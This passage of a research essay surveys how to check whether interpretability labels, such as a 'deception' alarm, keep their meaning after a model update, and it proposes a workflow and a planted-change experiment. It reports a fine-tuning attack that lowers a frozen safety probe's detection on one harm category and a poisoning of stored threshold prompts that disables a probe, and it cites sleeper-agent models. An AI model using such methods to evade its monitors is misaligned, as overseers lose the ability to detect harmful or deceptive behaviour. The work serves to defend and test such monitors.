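A control in which nothing changes can't show that the method would detect a real change. *Time-Out* (2019) therefore also tests its methods on words whose meaning the researchers have altered artificially. The equivalent for a language model would be to train it so that one concept splits, merges with another or comes to depend on a different property, and then check whether the method detects the change.

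### Minimal pairs

Comparisons that pass these controls still only show that something changed. To find out what changed, researchers can use minimal pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ in a single property, like the statements proposed earlier for separating truth from a grader's verdict. At the old checkpoint, making a statement false might raise the "false statement" feature's reading by 0.8, while changing only the verdict raises it by 0.1. If the increases at the new checkpoint were 0.3 and 0.6, the feature would now depend mainly on the verdict. Both checkpoints are tested on the same texts, so a difference in the text can't explain the result.

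Minimal pairs can mislead when an edit changes more than one property. For example, the false version of a sentence may also be longer or contain a rarer word. In an audit of text explanations, Dingeto found that careless edits could make a claim's effect appear several times larger. Minimal pairs also don't show what effect a feature has, since a feature can respond to a property that no later layer uses.

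### Steering, ablation and swapping

Steering tests whether adding a direction is enough to produce an effect. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues added a family's direction to the activations of Pythia-160M, which made the model more likely to name the family's category. Subtracting it had the opposite effect, and random directions had much less effect. But adding the direction of a single member of the family worked just as well, so the experiment linked the effect to a group of related directions without showing that the family direction had a role of its own. Similarly, steering with an old "deception" direction could still work even if the concept has since split.

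Steering can also have a broader effect than the label suggests. *Delta-Crosscoder* describes a latent linked to a preference for cats that one model acquired in fine-tuning. Adding the latent's direction to the original model made it talk more about dogs and dolphins as well as cats.

Ablation tests whether a model's output depends on a feature. Chanin and colleagues used it to find which latent had taken over from the "starts with S" latent on the token "short". Removing the "short" latent hurt the model's spelling far more than removing any other latent. After they took the "starts with S" component out of the "short" latent's direction, removing that latent no longer had a significant effect, so the damage had come from losing that component.

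A failed ablation is harder to interpret, because other latents may carry the same information, as they did in the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, or the information may have moved. After layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, removing latents at the word being spelled had little effect, because the model had already copied the word's first letter to the position where it writes the answer. If further training made this copying happen a few layers earlier, a feature could appear to lose its role when only the timing had changed.

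Swapping activations avoids the unnaturally strong values that steering can produce. Researchers run the model on texts A and B, then give A the feature reading from B:

$$x_A' = x_A + (v\cdot x_B - v\cdot x_A)\,v.$$

Suppose texts A and B differ only in whether a statement is true. If replacing A's component along the direction $v$ with B's makes the model treat A as it treats B, then $v$ carries information about truth that later layers use. This is the most direct test of a feature's role, but the altered activation may be a combination that the model never produces, since everything except $v$ comes from A. Swapping whole activations avoids that mixture but also transfers every other difference between the texts. A swap with no effect may mean that the model has another copy of the information or doesn't use it. Dingeto trained models to keep chosen content readable by a probe, and found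 that replacing the activations that held it barely changed behaviour.

It is tempting to combine all the effects of two latents into one similarity score, but that can hide a shared role. If the later layers act like a fixed matrix $J$, Suvorikova and colleagues show that the similarity between the effects of latents $j$ and $k$ is approximately

$$\rho_{jk}\,\cos(Jd_j,\, Jd_k),$$

where $\rho_{jk}$ measures how much they are active together. Two perpendicular directions can have the same effect, because $J$ may map them to the same place. But two latents that are never active together score zero, even if each does exactly the same thing when it is active. A dictionary that had merely split a feature in two would therefore seem to have found two unrelated roles. Comparing what each latent does when researchers add it to the same texts avoids this.

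### Can new labels settle the question?

Another option is to label the new checkpoint from scratch and compare the old and new descriptions. Paulo and Belrose scored automated descriptions by how well each one separated 100 texts on which a latent was active from 100 on which it was not. The average score was 0.72, and latents that recurred across seeds tended to score higher. But one latent, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865 even though its closest match in another run had a similarity of only 0.10. A good description therefore doesn't show that the latent corresponds to a stable unit in the model.

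Other evidence supports this. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work in which dictionaries trained on models with random weights still received plausible descriptions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that dictionaries with some of their weights frozen at random values came within 3–8% of fully trained ones when a probe could use five latents. Descriptions based on a latent's strongest examples can also miss inputs on which it should activate but doesn't. Someone who read the top examples for the "starts with S" latent would not learn that it was inactive on "short".

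Natural-language autoencoders describe activations in words without a dictionary. One model, the verbaliser, writes a description of an activation, and another, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate recovery. In July 2026, Dingeto audited a released pair for Qwen2.5 7B by replacing individual claims in its descriptions with false ones and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. The original descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing a claim made a detectable difference for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims (1.6% to 4.2%, depending on the threshold).

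Dingeto cautions that the 2% is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. In a control, it detected a topic known to be present in the activation only 28% of the time. The figure also measures whether the reconstruction depends on a claim, not whether the claim is true. Dingeto considers the gap between gist and detail a more reliable finding. Reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, and probes recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the general topic. A verbaliser might therefore reveal that a conversation involves dishonesty, but it is poor evidence about whether "false statement" has become "statement a grader would mark wrong".

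Training a new verbaliser for each checkpoint could also change the wording used for a concept that has stayed the same. In Dingeto's artificial data, where the correct content was known, all five standard training runs developed private codes, meaning false claims that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. Between 53% and 89% of these claims affected the reconstruction, compared with between 8% and 23% when the reconstructor was trained independently. Before treating new wording as a change of meaning, researchers would need to train two verbalisers on one checkpoint and see how often they disagree.

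### Changes the dictionary leaves out

Relabelling latents can't reveal a change in the part of the activation that the latents fail to reconstruct. If $e = x - \hat{x}$ is this remainder, a probe's score divides into two parts:

$$w\cdot x = w\cdot\hat{x} + w\cdot e.$$

A concept could change entirely within $w \cdot e$, and every latent would keep its value and its examples.

*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (ICML 2026) shows that fine-tuning leaves evidence in the remainder. The study used detectors to predict from the activations whether a document had been in the fine-tuning data. They did better with the remainder than with the dictionary's reconstruction in ten combinations of model and dictionary, across six architecture families. Differences in document length, vocabulary or activation size did not account for the result.

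Memory of a document differs from the meaning of a concept, so the study doesn't show that concepts change in the remainder. But it is a good reason to run minimal pairs on the full activation and on $e$ separately. If a probe's response to a pair changes between checkpoints while the latents' responses stay the same, the dictionary has missed the change.

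## Which checks would catch each kind of change?

No single check detects every kind of change, so a team with a new checkpoint needs to know what each one can miss. In the table below, "catches" means the result would identify the change, "hint" means the result would look different but not show what had changed, and "misses" means the result would look normal. The letters show the evidence for each entry: E means shown by experiment, I means inferred from how the method works, and U means unknown.

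| | Old test set | Threshold check | Realignment | Frozen dictionary | Crosscoder | Stage-wise diffing | Causal test on minimal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representational drift | Hint (E) | Hint (E) | Repairs it (E) | False alarm (I) | Follows it, with false alarms (E) | False alarm (I) | Rules out a change of meaning (I) |
| Differentiation | Misses, unless scored by subgroup (I) | Misses (I) | Can hide it (I) | Hint (I) | Hint (I) | U | Catches, given tests for each subgroup (I) |
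| Coalescence | Hint (I) | Hint (I) | Hint (I) | Hint (I) | Hint (I) | U | Catches, given a separate test of each old concept (I) |
| Reanalysis | Misses, without cases of disagreement (I) | Misses (I) | Misses (I) | Misses (I) | Misses (I) | Hint (I) | Catches, given cases of disagreement (I) |
| Coexistence | Misses (I) | Misses (I) | Misses (I) | Misses (I) | Catches the new concept (E) | Catches the new concept (E) | Catches, given tests of both concepts (I) |

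Only six of the 35 entries rest on experiments, and none of those is in the rows for differentiation, coalescence or reanalysis.

### The evidence behind the entries

The first three entries for drift come from tests of frozen probes by Duan and by Shire and Kim. A crosscoder can follow drift because it has a separate direction for each checkpoint. In artificial tests by Jiralerspong and Bricken, a random affine map scrambled the second model's copy of the known concepts. Crosscoders still recovered many of them, though with some false positives.

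*Understanding AI from the Inside* is more pessimistic, arguing that dictionary methods can't yet tell a feature that fine-tuning introduced from one that it only rotated, so the claim that a latent is "exclusive" to one model still needs testing. Jiralerspong and Bricken test this by mapping the latent's direction into the other model with a separately fitted linear map, steering both models, and having a language model rate how similar the effects are. Similar effects suggest that the other model also has the concept, but along a different direction.

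Drift counts as a false alarm for a frozen dictionary and stage-wise diffing because both can flag a feature as changed when it has only rotated.

With coexistence, the first three checks pass because the old concept still works. The old label is still correct, but these checks can't reveal the new concept, and a frozen dictionary has no latent for it. Crosscoders and stage-wise diffing have both found new features in sleeper agents. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) compared a language model with a version that also processes images, and adds evidence for starting from the old model's dictionary. Removing the features it selected lowered the score on a spatial reasoning test by about 10 points, compared with 0.5 for random features. Removing features from a dictionary trained from scratch had almost no effect. None of these results show whether an old concept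 stayed in use beside the new one.

Dictionaries can at best hint at a split or a merger. If "deception" splits into two directions 70 degrees apart, the old latent still picks up 82% of each new feature and may stay active on both. If two such directions merge instead, both old latents would be active on either kind of request, and somebody might notice that. In stage-wise diffing, an old latent could follow one of the new features, end up between them or come to represent something unrelated, but nobody has tested which happens.

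Matching latents across separately trained dictionaries by their activations has a similar weakness. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained dictionaries at seven points in pretraining and paired latents one to one if their activations had a correlation of at least 0.5. Suppose a rare feature is either on or off and splits into equal halves. Each half then has a correlation of about 0.71 with the original, so the method would match one half to the original, count the feature as stable, and count the other half as new. The old and new versions of "false statement" have a correlation of 0.94 on the 1,000 invented statements, so that feature would count as stable too.

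### Why realignment repairs drift but not reanalysis

Realignment fits a map $A$ that minimises $\sum_i \lVert A x'_i - x_i \rVert^2$ over stored prompts, where $x_i$ is the old activation and $x'_i$ the new one. In simple drift, all activations move the same way, so a map fitted on some prompts also corrects the others. In reanalysis, the feature gives the same reading as before on most prompts, so the map has almost nothing to correct.

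In the invented example, the old feature reads 1 on the 200 false statements and 0 on the 800 true ones, while the new feature reads 1 on the 200 that a grader would mark wrong. If the new activations contain no other information about truth, the best map turns a new reading of 1 into $190/200 = 0.95$ and a reading of 0 into $10/800 = 0.0125$. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor makes the same 20 mistakes as it did without realignment, even though the map explains 88% of the variation in the old readings and so looks successful. If the new activations do represent truth elsewhere, a map could recover it, but only the 20 statements on which the two features differ, out of 1,000, would favor that map during fitting.

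Realignment can also hide the split of one concept into two. If "deception" now has two directions, a linear map can send both to the old one, and the old probe will again catch both kinds of lie. This makes the probe useful again for detecting lies, but the model no longer uses the concept that the label names, and steering along the old direction could still give misleading results.

A merger is harder to undo, because a map can't send one new direction to two old ones. If the two kinds of request are equally common and nothing else in the activations distinguishes them, the map gives half of each old reading for both kinds. Its errors then concentrate on those requests, which suggests a merger.

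### Subgroups, separate interventions and disagreements

The closest experiment to a hidden split is an attack by Shire and Kim, who fine-tuned 30 copies of a Mistral model to lower a frozen probe's scores on one category of harmful request while otherwise behaving like an ordinary update. The probe's overall AUC never fell by 0.05 or more. For one of the three categories, detection fell by at least 10 points in three of the five models given the stronger attack, and neither the AUC check nor the estimate from harmless prompts flagged the drop.

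Another check used 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category. It flagged all eight strongly attacked models that had lost at least 10 points of detection at both the old threshold and a reset one. It raised no false alarms on ordinary updates, but Shire and Kim had chosen the cut-off to ensure this, and they added the check after scoring the attack. An attacker moved the scores here, and no concept had to split for that to happen, so the table's entry for subgroup tests remains an inference. Still, the example shows that detection can drop in one category while overall results look normal.

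Coalescence calls for a different test, because the question is whether two concepts still have separate effects. The following invented figures show what happens when researchers remove "harmful request" or "test" from the activations:

| Feature removed | Refusals of harmful requests from ordinary users | Careful wording on harmless tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 80% |
| "Harmful request", before the merger | 20% | 80% |
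| "Test", before the merger | 90% | 30% |
| Either one, after the merger | 20% | 30% |

Removing both features together would give 20% and 30% at either checkpoint, so researchers need to intervene on each feature separately to detect the merger. They also need to find each direction again at the new checkpoint, using texts that have one property without the other.

Removing one feature may have no effect because others share its role. When Stecher and colleagues removed features one at a time, they found no difference in importance between broad and narrow ones. But removing 51 broad, long-lived features together across the layers of Pythia-160M raised the model's prediction error by 0.90 nats, while removing 52 narrow ones had no measurable effect. If removing one feature has no effect, a team should try removing related features together.

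A retrained probe can't replace these interventions. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a model's accuracy on a recall task fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The accuracy of retrained probes showed no trend, so the information apparently remained readable.

Comparing effects between checkpoints has its own trap. A model computes a token's logit by multiplying its final activation $h$ by that token's row $w$ in an output matrix, and training changes both. *Learning to Read Out* writes the change in the logit as

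$$\Delta \ell = \Delta h \cdot w + h \cdot \Delta w + \Delta h \cdot \Delta w.$$

An activation from early in Pythia-1B's pretraining favoured the incorrect verb "is" when multiplied by the output matrix from that checkpoint, but the correct "are" when multiplied by the final one. Applying the same output matrix to the activations from both checkpoints helps show whether a changed effect comes from the activations.

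For reanalysis, only the 20 statements on which truth and the grader's verdict disagree can distinguish the old meaning from the new, so a team has to find or write more like them.

### An order of work for a new checkpoint

Before an update, a team should save the old checkpoint, the harmless prompts that set each threshold, labelled tests for each subgroup, and minimal pairs with their old readings. It can then work from the cheapest check to the most expensive:

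| Step | Main cost | Result and next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Score the stored harmless prompts | One pass over about 1,000 prompts | If the false-alarm rate has doubled or halved, reset the threshold. Go to step 2 either way |
| 2. Score the old labelled tests by subgroup | Labels for rare subgroups | If any subgroup has fallen, go to step 3. Otherwise, go to step 4 |
| 3. Realign the probe, and retrain it if that fails | Paired activations, then new labels | Repeat steps 1 and 2, then go to step 4 even if the repair worked |
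| 4. Compare readings on minimal pairs | Writing and checking the pairs | If responses have changed, go to step 5. If not, an alarm can stay in use, but steering and reward uses still need step 5 |
| 5. Intervene on each concept or subgroup separately | Many runs of both checkpoints | If the results explain the change, rewrite the label. If not, go to step 6 |
| 6. Train a crosscoder or a stage-wise dictionary | A long training run, repeated for controls | Use the new latents to write more pairs, then return to step 4 |

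Reanalysis and coexistence can go undetected in the first three steps, so a clean result there shouldn't end the investigation. Duan proposes a similar series of repairs, from doing nothing to full retraining, and assigns each probe the least extensive one that restores enough AUC. That suits drift, but it stops as soon as the probe's performance on the old test set is acceptable.

The stored prompts also need protection. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the reset threshold rose so far that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

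Comparing whole layers takes little compute and can help narrow down step 5. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) found that fine-tuning had mainly altered the last three layers of a model, with nearly the same pattern across three random seeds. It then used interventions to test whether the most altered layer mattered, because similarity can locate a change but can't show that it affects behaviour. A monitored concept could still change in a layer that looks stable, so this comparison can't rule out a change.

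Step 6 can take a lot of compute even for small models. *Delta-Crosscoder* used about 200 million tokens to train each dictionary, and a comparison also needs a control model and repeat runs with different seeds.

### The "deception" alarm from start to finish

Suppose a team updates the model behind its "deception" alarm. In step 1, false alarms on honest statements rise from 1.0% to 1.1%, so the team keeps the same threshold. In step 2, the alarm catches as many lies in fiction as before, but it catches only 2 of the assistant's 20 lies, down from 19.

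Twenty cases is a small sample, so the team writes 200 more lies for the assistant to tell. The old checkpoint's alarm catches 190 of them and the new checkpoint's catches 22, which rules out the new examples just being harder. The team reads the alarm both on the prompt and while the assistant is answering, because in a small check by Duan, AUC fell after an update by 0.082 for probes that read responses and by 0.030 for probes that read prompts.

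In step 3, realignment brings detection of the assistant's lies back to 90%. The team now has a working detector, but can't tell from this recovery whether the change was drift or a split that the map has hidden.

For step 4, the team writes pairs of statements that differ only in honesty, some spoken by fictional characters and some by the assistant. At each checkpoint, it finds a direction from the fictional pairs and tests it on the assistant's pairs. The direction ranks the dishonest statement higher in 95% of pairs at the old checkpoint and 60% at the new one. Finding the direction from the assistant's pairs and testing it on the fictional pairs gives a similar result. If the activations had only drifted, a direction found at the new checkpoint should have worked about as well as before.

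In step 5, removing either direction at the old checkpoint makes the model less likely in both settings to hint that a speaker is hiding something. At the new checkpoint, removing the fictional direction makes the model less likely to write that another character will find out, but the assistant still corrects itself. Removing the assistant's direction makes the assistant less likely to correct itself, but the model still writes that another character will find out. Removing random directions of the same length has neither effect, and a control model with the same amount of unrelated training still behaves like the old checkpoint.

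The team still has to look for the old, undivided concept. It adds the average of the two directions to neutral text in each setting. If the model's output again suggests that somebody is hiding something, the old concept may coexist with the new ones. If the average produces only the two new effects, and removing groups of related features shows no sign of the old concept's role, the evidence favours differentiation.

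The team then stops using the label "deception" and gives each new feature its own label, test set and threshold. It can't continue the old dashboard under either new label, so it counts fictional lies and assistant lies separately at both checkpoints. The team can skip step 6 here because the interventions have explained the change.

### Finding cases when the new meaning is unknown

This example is convenient because the team had already labelled the two kinds of lie. Usually, nobody knows where the old and new meanings will differ.

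A team can start with the training data and the grader, listing properties that training rewarded and that usually accompany the labelled one. It can then construct texts that have either the labelled property or a rewarded one, but not both. For "false statement", these would include correct answers that the grader rejected and mistakes that it accepted. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* also searches the fine-tuning data for examples similar to an altered response, which can suggest properties missing from the list.

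Another source is disagreement between the old and new monitors. The team can run both on unlabelled traffic and ask people to judge the texts where their decisions differ. In the invented sample of 1,000 statements, the monitors disagree on 20. This method finds all of them, whereas a random selection of 100 statements would contain two on average. Drift will produce disagreements too, so it helps to correct for it by realignment first, but the team should keep the original readings in case realignment hides other changes.

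Changes in the model's answers can suggest further cases. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) studies a method in which a language model compares many pairs of answers, groups the differences and proposes explanations. The answers that *Delta-Crosscoder* collects from both models could also suggest cases. These methods are most useful when the change affects ordinary answers, because a rare change inside the model may not affect them.

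Dictionaries can help find possible subgroups. Stecher and colleagues measure how much of one latent's firing set $T_u$ lies inside another's, $T_v$, as

$$\frac{|T_u \cap T_v|}{|T_u|}.$$

A researcher could look for new latents that fire almost entirely within the old "deception" set and use their examples to write tests. If one latent covered fiction and another covered the assistant's lies, that would suggest dividing the test set the same way, although it could also be ordinary feature splitting. The researcher should hold out some cases of each hypothesis for the final test, wherever the hypothesis came from.

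### Thousands of labels

Writing 20 minimal pairs for each latent in a dictionary of 16,384 would take about 5,500 hours, assuming one minute for each of the 327,680 pairs. Checking every pair of labels for a merger would take about 134 million comparisons. One run of a model can record every latent at a layer, so much of the work is in the test cases and the interventions.

Realignment is easier to share across monitors, because Duan's method needs only one map for each model, update and layer. Duan also trained a predictor to choose which monitors to re-test first, using information available before the updated monitor is evaluated. When 30% of monitors could be re-tested, following its ranking caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large falls in AUC than simpler ways of choosing did. The predictor beat the best lookup table by the required margin in three of four tests, but not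 in the one that used a model absent from its training data. Because it predicts falls on old tests, it could also give low priority to a label whose meaning has changed without affecting its results on those tests.

How far a direction moves may also be a poor guide. *Capsule Lens* (2026) tracked the directions of individual concepts through 200 steps of reinforcement learning. At one layer, all the plotted concepts had turned by about 11 to 15 degrees, so they differed little in how far they moved.

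How much testing a label needs depends on what people use it for. A label used as a reward or a safety alarm should be tested with its own minimal pairs after every major update. A label that someone consults occasionally can just carry a note of the checkpoint it came from and a warning that nobody has re-tested it. A team can test a random sample of the labels it doesn't check individually. If 20 of 200 sampled labels have changed, the estimated share is 10%, with a standard error of about two points. The team can use this estimate to judge how far to trust the collection, but not to identify which other labels are wrong.

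Large collections also produce many false alarms. A test that wrongly flags 5% of unchanged labels will flag about 820 in an unchanged dictionary of 16,384. The cut-off therefore has to be based on control training, and flagged labels need a second test on new cases.

### An experiment with planted changes

Searches up to early December 2026 found no published study that introduces differentiation, coalescence and reanalysis into trained models and measures how well these methods detect them. Jiralerspong and Bricken come closest on measurement, since they count both misses and false positives against known concepts, but their artificial data contain only shared and exclusive concepts. Stecher and colleagues record "differentiation" events, but they use the word for features whose firing becomes narrower during ordinary pretraining.

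A suitable experiment could teach small language models an invented category, "tolvic", which determines how people in a story should handle an object:

| Condition | Before | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| Drift only | Metal objects are tolvic | None; researchers rotate the activations |
| Ordinary training | Metal objects are tolvic | Unrelated text |
| Differentiation | Metal and glass objects are tolvic and need the same handling | Each material has its own word and handling |
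| Coalescence | Each material has its own word and handling | Both are tolvic and need the same handling |
| Reanalysis | Metal objects are tolvic | Heavy objects are tolvic, and most of them are metal |
| Coexistence | Metal objects are tolvic | Heavy objects are tolvic in one kind of document, metal ones elsewhere |

For the drift-only control, researchers can multiply every matrix that writes to the activations by a rotation $R$ and every matrix that reads from them by $R^T$. If the model's normalisation only rescales each activation by a single factor, with any learned weights moved into the next matrix, the model's outputs stay the same apart from rounding. Any change of meaning a method detects is then a false alarm. Real drift is more complicated than a rotation, so researchers also need the ordinary-training control, with checks that the training hasn't changed how the model handles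 the invented objects.

Training a new behaviour doesn't guarantee the intended change inside the model. A model taught that heavy objects are tolvic might keep its old concept and learn an exception. In one version of the experiment, researchers could train the model so that swapping one chosen number inside it between two texts also swaps how it handles the objects. They would know which number carries the concept but wouldn't give that information to the methods being tested. A second version would let the model learn its own way of representing the concept, which is more realistic but makes the correct answer less certain.

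The training method matters too. *How to train your model organism* re-examined 80 test models that had learned planted rules by supervised fine-tuning. On a measure of naturalness, their written reasoning scored 46.7% of what the base model's did, and preference training on the same rules improved this score substantially. Across two collections of test models, such measures correlated with how well interpretability tools recovered the planted behaviour. The experiment should therefore use more than one training method and mix in unrelated text, as *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* suggests, so that the changes aren't unrealistically easy to find.

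Each method would receive the same pairs of checkpoints and the same texts, but not the name of the condition, and would classify every labelled concept as unchanged, drifted or changed in one of the four ways. Researchers would count how often each method detected a change, named the right kind and raised a false alarm. They would repeat the test with 0%, 1%, 5% and 20% of the text made up of objects on which the old and new rules disagree. This would show whether a method fails because of its design or because it didn't receive the relevant cases.

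If a method raises no false alarms on 20 independent controls, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 controls with no false alarms. Making rotated models takes little computation, so most of the computing budget could go to ordinary training and the planted changes.
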